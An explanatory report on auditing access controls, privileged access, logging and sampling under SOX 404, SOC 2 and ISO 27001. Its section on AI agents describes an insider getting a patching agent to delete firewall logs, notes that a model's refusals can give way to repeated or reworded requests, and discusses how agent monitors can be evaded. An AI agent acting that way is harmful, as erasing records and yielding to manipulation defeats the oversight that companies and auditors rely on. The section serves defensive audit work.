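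### When Anthropic's first reports fall due

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company ticked the box for a non-accelerated filer and left the box for an emerging growth company blank, and both choices are relevant to section 404.

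Non-accelerated filers do not need an auditor's opinion on ICFR. Companies that have been reporting to the SEC for less than a year normally have this status, but Anthropic will not keep it for long. Emerging growth companies, which are newly listed and have annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, can go without the auditor's opinion for up to five years, but Anthropic is far too large to qualify.

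Current SEC rules also let any newly listed company leave out management's report and the auditor's opinion on ICFR until its second annual report. If Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December, its first annual report, for 2026, will be due in early 2027 and need only include, in their place, a statement that the company is using this transition period. Management's first assessment would come in the report for 2027, in early 2028.

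The auditor's first opinion should be due in that same report, because Anthropic will almost certainly have become a large accelerated filer by the end of 2027. To qualify, it must have been reporting for at least a year, have filed one annual report, and have had at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors at the end of June 2027. It sold more than $90 billion of shares in the offering, so it should meet the last condition. Large accelerated filers must file within 60 days of the end of the year, so the report would be due by 29 February 2028.

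The change that the SEC proposed in May 2026 could delay the auditor's opinion. If it takes effect in time, and Anthropic has to complete five years of reporting first, the opinion might not be due until the report for 2031. Management's assessment would still be due in early 2028. Anthropic appears to be preparing for both, since it says in its advert for the security controls post that it prefers candidates who have taken a company through a first-year assessment under 404(a) and 404(b).

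Large companies fairly often report weak internal controls in their first assessments. Intelligize's *Large Filers Struggling with Internal Controls After Going Public* covers 560 US companies that listed between 2020 and 2022. Of the large accelerated filers among them, 17 percent reported weak internal controls, compared with 3.3 percent of smaller reporting companies. Part of the gap may exist because many smaller companies have no auditor testing their controls. A material weakness in Anthropic's first report would therefore not be extraordinary. If it concerned staff access, it would most likely involve systems such as billing or the ledger, and investors could learn of it without learning anything about who can use the company's unreleased models.

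## Testing a periodic review of user access

An auditor testing whether managers reviewed their staff's access needs more evidence than the managers' signatures. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) says that confirming someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control worked. This statement is about managers' reviews of financial figures, but it applies equally to access reviews. The auditor therefore has to trace the review from the list of users to the last removal of access.

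### What the company must do and what counts as evidence

Under SOC 2 criterion CC6.2, the company registers and authorises new users before giving them credentials, and removes the credentials when a user is no longer authorised. Criterion CC6.3 covers the rights those users hold. The AICPA's current text, *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023), gives each criterion a point of focus on periodic review. For CC6.2 the company checks whether credentials are still valid, and for CC6.3 whether access roles and rules are still appropriate. A leaver who can still log in is a CC6.2 problem. The engineer's leftover right to change program code falls under CC6.3, and a review that listed only users' names would not find it.

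Control 5.18 in the annex to ISO 27001:2022 requires the organisation to grant, review, change and remove access rights in line with its own access policy. It sets no interval for reviews, so the auditor holds the organisation to the one in that policy.

The PCAOB's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley 404 audits give more detail on how to test a control. Under paragraph .44 of AS 2201, the auditor tests a control's operation, including whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. Paragraph .50 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table applies that ranking to an access review, from weakest to strongest.

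| Test | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks a manager how she reviews access | She describes the policy, not what she actually does |
| Observation | Watches her review part of the list | She takes more care because the auditor is there |
| Inspection | Reads the list, her decisions and the removal tickets | She approved rights that she didn't understand |
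| Re-performance | Compares people's rights with their jobs and makes the decisions again | The auditor doesn't know the jobs well enough to judge |

Auditors can never rely on inquiry alone, and they should obtain more evidence as the risk rises. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control failed than that it worked. For example, a single missed review may be enough to show that a quarterly control failed, while showing that it worked all year takes evidence from more than one quarter.

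### Checking the list

Managers can only review the accounts they are shown, so the auditor should ask for the list they used, not a fresh copy, and the query that produced it. A query tells a system which records to extract, and one small condition can exclude a whole group of users. A query that selects only permanent staff leaves out contractors. One that selects only people who have logged in during the past 90 days leaves out forgotten, dormant accounts, which are among those most in need of review. A list of exactly 1,000 rows is also suspicious, because the export may have reached a row limit.

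The auditor then compares the list with the live system. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor selects accounts from the live system and looks for them on the list, because starting from the list can't reveal accounts missing from it. The auditor also selects accounts from the list and checks their rights in the system to test whether the list is accurate.

Paragraph .10 of *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, requires auditors who use information that the company produced to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so. They must also decide whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. A list that shows only "user" or "administrator" beside each name would probably not be detailed enough if the reviewer needs to know whose payroll records each person can open.

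The PCAOB amended this standard in 2024 to put more emphasis on IT general controls, where they apply. Its filing, published by the SEC as *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), explains that electronic information is more reliable when the controls over it are effective, but that auditors don't always have to test those controls and can test the information itself.

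This option is valuable for user lists because the access review is itself an IT general control. An administrator with excessive rights might be able to delete their own name from the export before a manager sees it. The auditor can reduce that risk by watching someone run the query and taking the result directly. Relying on the controls is a mistake if they are known to be weak. The PCAOB (2026) inspection report on the accounting firm Grant Thornton describes an audit in which the firm used data from a client's revenue systems, although the client had already identified a material weakness in the IT general controls over those systems.

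The next comparison is with HR records, which should show who has left and who has changed jobs. Contractors are often missing from those records, so the company may rely on a spreadsheet from a staffing agency. A new paragraph of AS 1105, .10A, then applies, because it covers electronic information that the company received from outside and gave to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and what the company did with it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

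Some changes do no harm, such as the PCAOB's example of converting a date from the European format to the American one. Even that deserves a check in a list of leavers, because a careless conversion can turn 3 April into 4 March. According to PCAOB (2025), the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company that uses the calendar year, they first apply to the 2026 audit. The amendments do not bind SOC 2 auditors, but the AICPA's attestation standards also require those auditors to evaluate whether information from the company is reliable.

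In July 2023, PCAOB staff reported that some audit teams had not tested whether the population they used to test user access controls was accurate and complete. The omission also weakened the teams' basis for relying on reports used elsewhere in the audit.

The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) gives the closest measure of how often this happens. About 17 percent of the comment forms from each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved insufficient testing of data or reports. A comment form is the inspectors' first notice to a firm that they have found a deficiency, so the figure is a share of the problems found, not of all audits. It also covers every kind of company data, and the PCAOB gives no separate figure for user lists.

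### Checking the reviewer and the decisions

Once the auditor has a reliable list, they can check whether the reviewers had the authority to remove access. A junior assistant who fills in the form for a director may not have it. The auditor can compare the reviewers with the organisation chart at the time of the review, and check that the company removed any access they refused to approve.

The auditor should also sort the decisions to find anyone who approved their own access. Some conflicts are less obvious, such as when two administrators approve each other's access. In another case in the Grant Thornton report, the firm missed a conflict at a consumer company. It had found people with risky combinations of duties in the process for paying suppliers. It relied on four other controls to compensate, but had itself found two of them ineffective, and a third did not cover all payments. The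 firm failed to notice that the fourth involved a person who had conflicting duties.

It is harder to check whether a reviewer knows enough to judge someone's access than whether the reviewer has the authority to approve it. For example, an engineer who has changed teams may still have a role called "REL-PUSH-2", which lets her install code on the live system. Her new manager knows what work she does, but the review list shows him only the role's name. He approves it because he trusts her and the name sounds technical. The system's owner would have recognised the name but might not have known that she had changed teams. A company can address this by having both people review the access, or by putting a plain description beside each role.

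The auditor can detect the problem by looking for role codes without descriptions and by asking a few reviewers what the roles they approved allow. A related problem arises when different people review different systems. If one person reviews access to the program code and another reviews access to the servers, each may see a right that looks reasonable without seeing that the same engineer has both. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors criticised an audit team for not considering how incomplete information affected a control owner's ability to perform the control. To test for this in access reviews, the auditor can join the two access lists and look for risky combinations of rights.

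Bulk approval is the failure that is hardest to detect from signatures. A manager with 60 accounts to review selects all of them and clicks "approve". If the system records the time of each decision, the auditor may find 60 approvals in 90 seconds. That is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the manager failed to consider each account. The manager may have spent an hour with a printed list beforehand, or all 60 people may hold the same basic role. Approvals spread over an afternoon don't prove that the manager considered the accounts, either.

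A better sign is whether people whose jobs changed lost any access rights. If 30 people moved teams during the quarter and none of them lost any, the reviewers probably weren't checking. The auditor can deliberately select those 30 people, but AS 1105 doesn't allow the results to be projected to everyone else on the list. The company can also add a few fictional entries that any attentive reviewer should reject. The share approved would directly measure inattention, and an auditor could inspect that result.

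The PCAOB (2026) inspection report on KPMG contains a finding about an access review at a financial company that KPMG audited. The company managed certain assets for its customers using passwords stored on mobile devices, and held recovery information in case the devices became inaccessible. KPMG chose to test a control over who had access to that information. The inspectors found that KPMG had not evaluated how the reviewers judged whether the access was reasonable, including how long people kept it. KPMG also had not tested any controls over the accuracy and completeness of the reports that the reviewers used. The finding shows that KPMG's evidence could not rule out inappropriate access, but it doesn't show that anyone had such access.

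The PCAOB said in 2024 that the most common deficiency it saw in auditors' testing of internal control over financial reporting involved controls with a review element. Audits have improved since then, at least at the largest firms. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the four largest firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 8 percent of inspected audits in 2025, down from 20 percent in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't apply to all audits. They also don't show how many of the problems involved access.

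### Checking removals and dates

A reviewer's decision to remove access takes effect only when someone changes the system. The instruction may stay in a spreadsheet that nobody sends to the IT team. Or a technician may remove a role and close the ticket without noticing that the user still has the same access through a group. Some companies also use software that assigns roles automatically by job title, which can restore the removed role overnight.

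For this reason, the auditor should confirm each removal in the live system rather than rely on a ticket marked "done". There are usually few enough removals to check them all. The auditor should check the user's rights some days after the removal, in case the software restored them, and use the system's own change record to find when the removal took effect.

It matters when the company extracted the list, when managers signed it and when access was removed. If the company extracted the list on 1 April and managers reviewed it on 20 June, the review did not cover anyone who joined in between. If the managers all signed the day after the auditor asked for the file, they may not have reviewed the list until then. A company can also decide on time who should lose access, then take two months to remove it.

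Even a punctual review can leave unneeded access in place for months. Suppose a company extracts its access lists on 1 March and 1 June, and completes the removals three weeks after each. A right that somebody stops needing on 2 March can last until 22 June, nearly four months, without any control failing. Companies therefore need a separate procedure for removing access when people leave or change jobs.

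### One review of 400 accounts

Suppose the payroll company reviews its main application every quarter. On 1 June it extracts a list of 400 active accounts, of which 372 belong to employees, 21 to contractors and 7 to software. Its 25 reviewers have until 15 June to decide which accounts to keep, and the IT team has until 22 June to remove the rest. The reviewers keep 388 accounts and tell the IT team to remove the other 12. The auditor arrives on 8 July.

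The auditor reads the query and finds no condition that would leave anyone out. An administrator runs it again while the auditor watches, and it now returns 401 accounts. According to the system's records, the company has created 14 accounts since 1 June and closed 2 because people left during the month. After the 12 removals are also subtracted, there should be 400 accounts (400 + 14 − 2 − 12), one fewer than the query returned.

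The comparison with HR records and the staffing agency's list shows that three people on the 1 June list had already left. The reviewers had marked all three for removal, so the review worked. But the company should have closed those accounts when they left, so the auditor notes a problem with the separate control on leavers.

Nobody reviewed their own account. Several reviewers explain convincingly what the roles on their lists allow. Every decision is dated between 3 and 15 June, and the IT team closed all 12 removal tickets by 19 June.

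Then the auditor looks up the 12 accounts in the live system and finds the extra one, which belongs to a contractor who left on 20 May. The technician disabled the contractor's company login, but the payroll application also accepts a separate password, which still works. An auditor who had only read the tickets would have passed all 12.

In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, this would appear as an exception. To judge how serious it is, the auditor checks when someone last used the account. The last use was on 14 May, which is reassuring. The auditor also reads the IT team's instructions for removing access. If they mention the separate password, the technician probably made a mistake. Otherwise, the control has a design fault, and people removed in earlier quarters may still be able to get in.

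The review misses the other error. In February, a payroll clerk received the right to change the bank accounts into which clients' employees are paid, because she was covering for a colleague on leave. The colleague came back in April. On 9 June, the clerk's manager sees a role named "Change bank details" and keeps it, because he remembers arranging it but forgets that she no longer needs it.

The review passes all of the auditor's tests. The list shows the clerk's rights accurately, and HR records show her in the same job. Her manager has the authority to decide and understands the role, and there is an approved request from February. The auditor would have found the error only by asking why she still needed the right, which means making the manager's decision again. Comparing her rights with those of other clerks might have prompted the auditor to ask.

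A client who reads the report will learn about the contractor but not the clerk, who is arguably the greater danger because she still works there, knows the system and can redirect people's wages. The tests show that a suitable person decided whether she should keep her access. They seldom show that the decision was correct, and they don't cover what she did with the access afterwards. The auditor would get the same results even if she had changed a bank account number the night before.

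An auditor can't reasonably be expected to make all 400 decisions again, because the managers know far more about the jobs. But the PCAOB's principle that higher risk calls for more evidence suggests that the auditor should remake the decisions about the few rights that could cause serious harm. If 15 people can change bank details, the auditor can ask about each of them in an afternoon.

That approach would help less with an AI developer's unreleased model. Even if managers carried out the access review perfectly and kept access only for researchers who need the model for their jobs, any of those researchers could still use it for something the developer forbids.

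## Testing privileged access and log review

Administrators can often bypass an application's limits and then erase the record. The auditor therefore has to find out who could act as an administrator during the audit period, and whether the company would have noticed if any of them had abused their access.

The main SOC 2 criterion on access is CC6.1, under which the company uses access security software, infrastructure and architecture to protect its information assets. The AICPA's points of focus include restricting "administrative authorities" and identifying software as well as people before giving them access. Control 8.2 in ISO 27001:2022, "Privileged access rights", requires the organisation to limit and manage how it grants and uses these rights, according to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 8.2*.

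Neither text explains how to carry out tests. The most useful public document for that is probably *FISCAM* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's manual for auditing federal information systems. It doesn't bind SOC 2 or ISO auditors, but a reader can use it to judge how thorough an auditor's tests were.

### What to ask for on each kind of privileged access

| Kind of access | Who holds it | Approval and expiry | Session records and later review |
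|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rights, which an administrator holds all the time | Every person with the rights, directly or through a group | Who approved each grant. Nothing expires, so access reviews have to catch rights that nobody needs | Records of administrators' actions, and evidence that someone else looked at them |
| Temporary rights, which software removes after a few hours | Everyone who can request them, and every grant in the period | The request, reason and approver, and when the rights actually ended | What the person did, compared with the reason given |
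| Emergency access, for crises when normal approval would take too long | Everyone who may use the emergency account | The conditions that justify its use, and when the company closed or reset it | A record of each session, and a prompt review by someone who took no part |
| Shared accounts, which several people log in to | Everyone who can get the password | Approval for the sharing, and a new password whenever someone leaves the group | A record that links each session to one person |
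| Service accounts, which software uses to log in to other software | The account's owner, and everyone who can read its password or key | Why the software needs the rights, and when the company last changed the password or key | Any logins by people or from unexpected machines |

People with standing rights are easy to undercount. A payroll application might have six administrators, but the people who run its database can read the same files, and whoever runs the sign-on system may be able to add themselves to either group. GAO tells the auditor to take a list of privileged accounts from the system itself and compare it with the company's record of who should have them.

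When administrator rights are temporary, a list of who holds them on one day is nearly useless. It could be empty even though 40 engineers had held those rights that quarter, so the auditor needs the record of every grant. The auditor should also check which accounts appeared while temporary rights were active, because an engineer could use a two-hour window to create a permanent account. Temporary rights are still usually an improvement on permanent ones. The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2* summarises the official guidance on the control, which recommends raising someone's rights only for the time a task needs.

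That guidance calls such temporary rights "break glass". Many companies use the phrase only for emergencies, so a reader should check what a report means by it. GAO calls an emergency account a "firecall ID". When a server fails at 3 a.m., the company may have to let someone in without the usual approval, and a reviewer has to check afterwards whether the access was justified. The auditor should use login records to identify each use of an emergency account, because someone abusing the account is unlikely to open a ticket. If there were nine logins and the company has seven tickets, the auditor asks about the two logins without tickets.

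When several people share an account, the log records what the account did but not who was using it. The ISO guidance says people should never share privileged accounts. GAO accepts sharing in specially approved cases, if the company has other controls that reduce the risk. One such control is software that releases the password to one named person at a time, so the auditor can match each release to a login.

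Service accounts can have the same problem without anyone intending it. Programmers sometimes write an account's password into the program that uses it, so anyone who can read the code can log in as the program. GAO has a separate test for this. Audits of three parts of the US Department of Homeland Security found that they had not taken all the necessary steps to check privileged users' access and secure service accounts, according to a summary reproduced by HSToday.

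A company can require a second person to approve either giving someone an access right or each use of it. At the payroll company, a manager might approve a clerk's right to change bank details, or a second clerk might have to confirm each change before it takes effect. Confirming each change protects much better against misuse, because it still works after a manager has trusted the wrong person. The auditor can test this rule by watching a clerk try to confirm her own change, and should also find out which administrators can switch the rule off.

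### Five questions about a log

A SOC 2 report may say that the company "logs and monitors privileged activity", but that phrase doesn't show which of five questions the auditor tested.

**Does the system record the activity?** The company chooses which events to record. GAO suggests including emergency access, the use of privileged accounts and changes to access settings. It says each record should show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and whose identity was used. A log that meets this description can still lack detail. For example, it might show that an administrator entered the payroll database at 14:02 and left at 14:40, but not what she read there. GAO leaves it to the company to decide, based on its assessment of risk, whether to record more, such as keystrokes and file transfers.

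A log can be incomplete because a disk fills up, or because someone sets up a new server and forgets to connect it to the log store. GAO has the auditor check whether the system warns anyone when logging fails, and whether they act on the warning. The auditor can also compare the list of all servers with the list of those sending records, or ask an administrator to do something harmless at a known time and then look for it in the log.

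**Can the people recorded in the log alter it?** GAO asks whether the administrators who control access can also change or delete the matching log records, or change the logging tools' settings. Companies often address this by immediately copying records to a store that a different team runs. The auditor should check whether anyone is on both teams and who can stop the copying, because an administrator who can't delete a record may still be able to prevent it from reaching the store.

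Nobody can read millions of log lines, so companies write rules that raise an alert for certain events. An event that matches no rule is noticed only if someone looks for it. Evidence of this kind of review would be the searches a reviewer ran and the questions they asked afterwards.

The auditor checks whether anyone follows up the alerts. Asking only the administrator whose activity triggered an alert is a weak investigation. GAO also has the auditor check whether the results of investigations reached the right people, and whether the company disciplined anyone when necessary.

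SOC 2 auditors commonly inspect the logging settings and a sample of alert tickets. This gives them some evidence about whether events are logged and alerts are followed up, but almost none about whether the log is complete, administrators can alter it, or anyone reviews entries that triggered no alert.

Under SOC 2's criterion CC7.2, the company monitors its systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and analyses them to decide whether they are security events. Under CC7.3, it evaluates those events to see whether they have caused, or could cause, a failure to meet its objectives, and acts if so. One of CC7.2's points of focus is that companies design detection measures to identify, among other things, "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel". This is the most direct description of staff misuse in the monitoring criteria. But points of focus are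 only guidance, so a company might satisfy CC7.2 with rules aimed mainly at outside hackers. A reader worried about staff misuse would need to look in the report for a control designed to detect it. Detecting "unauthorized" actions also depends on the company having set rules for what staff may do.

ISO 27001:2022 splits the subject differently, into two controls. Control 8.15, "Logging", requires the organisation to produce, store, protect and analyse logs. DeepSeas (2024), a security company, lists it as a merger of three controls from the 2013 edition, which separately covered recording events, protecting logs and logging what administrators do. A customer therefore learns less from a statement of applicability that marks 8.15 as implemented than from the three older entries, though the underlying duties are much the same. Control 8.16, "Monitoring activities", was new in 2022. It requires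 the organisation to watch networks, systems and applications for unusual behaviour and to evaluate possible incidents.

### A screenshot, 25 closed alerts and a re-run

The payroll company has a rule that alerts its security team whenever someone opens clients' bank details in the database rather than through the payroll application. The rule raised 140 alerts between January and June. The auditor collects three pieces of evidence.

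The first is a screenshot, taken on 8 July, of the main database server with logging switched on. It shows that logging was on that day, but someone could have switched it on that morning, and a second server with a copy of the same data might have no logging.

Next, the auditor selects 25 of the 140 alerts and reads the tickets. In each case, an analyst picked up the alert within a day, found an approved request that explained the access, and closed the ticket. This is decent evidence that the team follows up alerts, though it would be much weaker if the notes just said "expected activity". The sample provides no evidence about access that raised no alert, because the auditor drew all 25 from the list of alerts.

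Finally, the auditor reruns the company's rule on the stored log for the same six months. The rule returns 140 events, which match the alerts one for one, so the software applied the rule correctly to the records it had.

The auditor then reads the rule and finds that it excludes one service account, which sends the bank details to the bank each payday. Someone had added the exception to stop a monthly false alarm. Without the exception, the query returns 149 events, nine more than before. Six of the nine are the payday transmissions. The other three happened on weekday afternoons in May, when an administrator used the service account's password to log in from their own laptop.

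The software worked as the company had configured it, so this is a fault in design. The auditor would have missed it by re-running the rule without checking whether the rule served its stated purpose. Even 149 may be an undercount, because the query can't find events that never reached the log or that an administrator deleted.

| Question | Screenshot | 25 closed alerts | Re-run of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
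| Does the system record the activity? | The setting was on, for one server on one day | Yes, for those 25 events | Yes, for the 149 events found |
| Is the log complete? | No evidence | No evidence | Very little, because the query searches only what is in the log |
| Can administrators alter it? | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Does anyone review it? | No evidence | Only the events that raised alerts | No evidence, because the auditor did the searching |
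| Does anyone follow up alerts? | No evidence | Yes, if the notes give reasons | No evidence, though it shows which events should have raised one |

### When AI agents hold the credentials

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what steps to take towards a goal, and then takes them using other software. It needs credentials to log in to that software, so an auditor can begin by treating it as an unusual service account. GAO's manual already calls for a unique identity for each user "or process acting on behalf of a user", and restricts privileged accounts to people or processes with a legitimate need. Auditors can therefore use existing criteria to ask which agents have administrator rights.

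A service account normally runs a fixed program, whereas an agent does what somebody asks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a company that lets an agent write to almost any file so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

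An access review would find no problem with the agent, which needs write access for its job, or with the insider, who has no special rights. The log, if it survived, would show the agent doing something it was authorised to do. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them.

To catch this, the company needs to record both the agent's identity and the person's. The auditor can select some of the agent's actions and try to trace each one back to whoever asked for it. The company's systems should also check both the person's rights and the agent's at every request, because the agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a permission checked only at start-up. The auditor can test this in a copy of the payroll system by having a clerk ask the agent to change a bank account that she has no right to change.

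If the agent refuses, the auditor needs to know what stopped it. An ordinary permission check returns the same result every time, so a single test can be good evidence. A refusal by the model itself is weaker evidence. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), guidance that COSO commissioned, describes generative AI systems as probabilistic, so the clerk might succeed on her fifth attempt or with different wording.

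Emett also recommends a named owner for each AI tool and, where the stakes are high, logs of details such as prompts, outputs, the model version and any plugins. Conventional logs seldom record this much. For the patching agent, a conventional log might contain the command that deleted the firewall records but not the request that led to it.

Agents are harder to list than administrators, because some agents create others to handle parts of a task. According to a practitioner's summary on the site jcmunera, the six agencies want companies to keep a registry of authorised agents, check it against the agents actually running, and use credentials that expire quickly. The auditor can treat these agents like temporary access rights and ask for every identity the company's systems created in the period.

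*Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) lists the controls that companies are likely to have already: human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, activity logs, and role-based access. An engineer who approves 200 agent requests a day may be reading very few of them, so the auditor should check what the approver saw and how often requests were rejected. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that companies should be able to interrupt or halt an agent where necessary. An auditor can watch someone do this and check that the agent's credentials also stop working.

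SOC 2 auditors are not required to follow any of this guidance. The six agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but that advice is of little help to an auditor whose client has already given an agent administrator rights.

An agent can take thousands of actions in an hour, so no person will read all of its session records. The company will probably use software, perhaps including another model, to flag suspicious ones. Emett points out that monitoring systems also need monitoring, and CC7.2 has a similar point of focus about detection tools. The auditor could ask the company to plant 20 sessions that contain forbidden actions and count how many the tool flags. If it flags 17, the auditor should check what the three missed sessions have in common, because an insider could learn to avoid detection the same way.

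## Working out what the samples and dates can show

The payroll company's auditor read 25 of the 140 alert tickets and found nothing wrong. If 11 of the 140 had been bad, the auditor would still have had about a 10 percent chance of picking 25 good ones. A reader can do this kind of calculation for many of the tests in a report, and a simpler one for the dates.

Auditors call such a test attribute sampling. Each item passes or fails, and the auditor uses the failures in the sample to judge the failure rate in the whole population. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate they could accept without changing their view of the control. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less if the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample alone, and 10 percent or more if other tests will also provide evidence. SOC 2 auditors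 don't have to follow this standard, but the arithmetic is the same for them.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a control fails in a share *p* of all cases, and the auditor picks *n* cases at random. Each case has a chance of 1 − p of being good, so the chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants 90 percent confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 10 percent of the time:

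(1 − p)^n = 1 − confidence

p = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/n)

For 25 items, 0.1^(1/25) is 0.912, so the upper bound on the deviation rate is 8.8 percent. For 60 items, 0.1^(1/60) is 0.962, so the bound is 3.8 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the bounds are 11.3 percent for 25 items and 4.9 percent for 60.

The 90 percent describes the method, which would produce a clean sample at most one time in ten if the true rate were 8.8 percent or more. That isn't quite the same as a 90 percent chance that this company's rate is below 8.8 percent. That chance would also depend on how good the control seemed before the test.

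The bound rises quickly once the auditor finds a deviation. The figures below assume 90 percent confidence and come from a table in the AICPA's sampling guide, as reproduced by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill.

| Items tested | No deviations | One deviation | Two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| 40 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 6.4% | 8.7% |

If an auditor finds one deviation in a sample of 25, the best estimate of the deviation rate is 4 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be more than 12 percent.

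The formula assumes a large population. Beyond a few hundred items, the population's size has almost no effect on the rate, so the number of bad items grows roughly in proportion to the population. A rate of 8.8 percent means about 12 bad tickets out of 140, but 88,000 bad entries in a log of a million, which is closer to the scale of an AI developer's use records.

The formula also works only if items are selected at random, and auditors don't always do that. Many use haphazard selection, in which a person picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias. Linford & Company, an accounting firm that specialises in SOC reports, also lists block sampling as a method, such as taking the five most recent events. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India's *Standard on Internal Audit (SIA) 5, Sampling* (2008) warns against using blocks to draw conclusions about a whole population,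 because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other. If the payroll company knows its auditor is coming in July, it may close the accounts of the five most recent leavers more carefully than earlier ones.

If the auditor selects an access request and nobody can find the approval, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily treat the request as a deviation, unless another procedure can show whether it was approved. Replacing it with another request would make the control look better than it was.

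### How many items auditors test

Sample sizes depend mainly on how often the control runs. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives the sizes in the AICPA's guide and those of seven large firms. The table also includes the Indian institute's minimum sizes for internal auditors, where the lower figure is for controls that are less likely to fail.

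| How often the control runs | AICPA guide | Seven firms in the UK | Indian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many times a day | Depends on the rates chosen | 10–60 | 25–40 |
| Daily | Not compared | Not compared | 15–25 |
| Weekly | 5–9 | 4–11 | 5–8 |
| Monthly | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Yearly | Not compared | Not compared | 1 |

Under the formula, an auditor who tests ten items and finds no deviations can be 90 percent confident only that the deviation rate is below about 21 percent. The FRC says that firms seldom use samples that small, and do so only where the risk is low and the auditor needs little assurance from the control.

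The figure of 25 seems to come from a common target. Representatives of nine firms, including the four largest accounting firms, worked with the academic William Messier on *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004). They wrote that a statistical sample for a frequent manual control typically gives high assurance only if the auditor can be 90 percent confident that the deviation rate is no more than 10 percent. A sample of 22 items with no deviations is just enough to meet that target, and 25 leaves a small margin. The framework excludes deficiencies in IT general controls, which include most access controls in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, but firms use similar sample sizes for those controls.

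Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national sampling experts of six large firms. Of the five that gave figures for tests of controls, most used 90 or 95 percent confidence and tolerable deviation rates of 5 to 10 percent, and typically planned for no deviations. Those choices produce samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm went as low as 60 percent confidence, which Christensen and colleagues thought it might use for audits that don't include an opinion on internal control. At that level, nine items with no deviations would be enough for a tolerable rate of 10 percent.

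Two firms can therefore both report a clean test when one has looked at more than twice as many items as the other. The survey describes policy, so it doesn't show what audit teams did. The FRC also looked at some audits, and in several it found that items recorded as "random" selections had been chosen haphazardly. Some firms also struggled at first to explain how they had derived their methods from the underlying statistics, in some cases because they had done so decades earlier.

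The report may not give the sample size. The international board that sets standards for reports on service companies decided not to require auditors to disclose it unless they found a deviation. Supporters argued that readers might misinterpret the number without knowing about the other evidence. They may be right, but readers need to know whether the auditor tested 10 items or 60 to judge the result, so it is worth asking for the number.

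Access reviews are awkward to sample because a company may hold only four a year, each with hundreds of decisions. The auditor chooses which reviews to examine and then which accounts within them. If the payroll company skipped one of its four reviews, an auditor who picks two quarters at random has a 50 percent chance of missing the gap. Checking that all four reviews took place would take very little work, and a customer commissioning an audit could reasonably insist on it.

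### Enlarging the sample after a deviation

Linford & Company has published an example of what it does when it finds a deviation in a test. A company with 389 employees says that all of them attend security training, and the auditor checks 25. If one did not attend, the auditor enlarges the sample to 40, and if there is a second deviation, to 60. After a third, the auditor stops and concludes that the control isn't working.

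The table's bounds for the three stages are all under 10 percent (8.8 percent for no deviations in 25, 9.4 percent for one in 40 and 8.7 percent for two in 60), but they assume that the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand. An auditor who enlarges the sample only after finding deviations gives the control extra chances to pass.

Suppose a control is so bad that 10 percent of all items deviate from it. It can pass in three ways.

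| Route to a pass | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No deviations in the first 25 | 0.9^25 | 7.2% |
| One in the first 25, none in the next 15 | (25 × 0.1 × 0.9^24) × 0.9^15 = 0.199 × 0.206 | 4.1% |
| One in the first 25, one in the next 15, none in the last 20 | 0.199 × (15 × 0.1 × 0.9^14) × 0.9^20 = 0.199 × 0.343 × 0.122 | 0.8% |
| Any of these | Sum | 12.1% |

The bad control therefore passes about 12 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent if the auditor tests 25 items and accepts no deviations. A fixed sample of 60 with two deviations allowed would let it through only about 5 percent of the time. (Linford's example doesn't cover two deviations in the first 25. The calculation treats that as a failure, and letting the auditor go straight to 60 would raise the total to about 13 percent.)

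Linford says its sample sizes give at least 90 percent confidence. The whole procedure gives slightly less, about 88 percent, that the deviation rate is below 10 percent. A pass gives 90 percent confidence that the rate is below about 10.6 percent.

Enlarging the sample also makes an auditor less likely to fail a fairly reliable control. If only 2 percent of items are deviant, a test of 25 items that allows no deviations fails the control 40 percent of the time, while Linford's procedure fails it 12 percent of the time.

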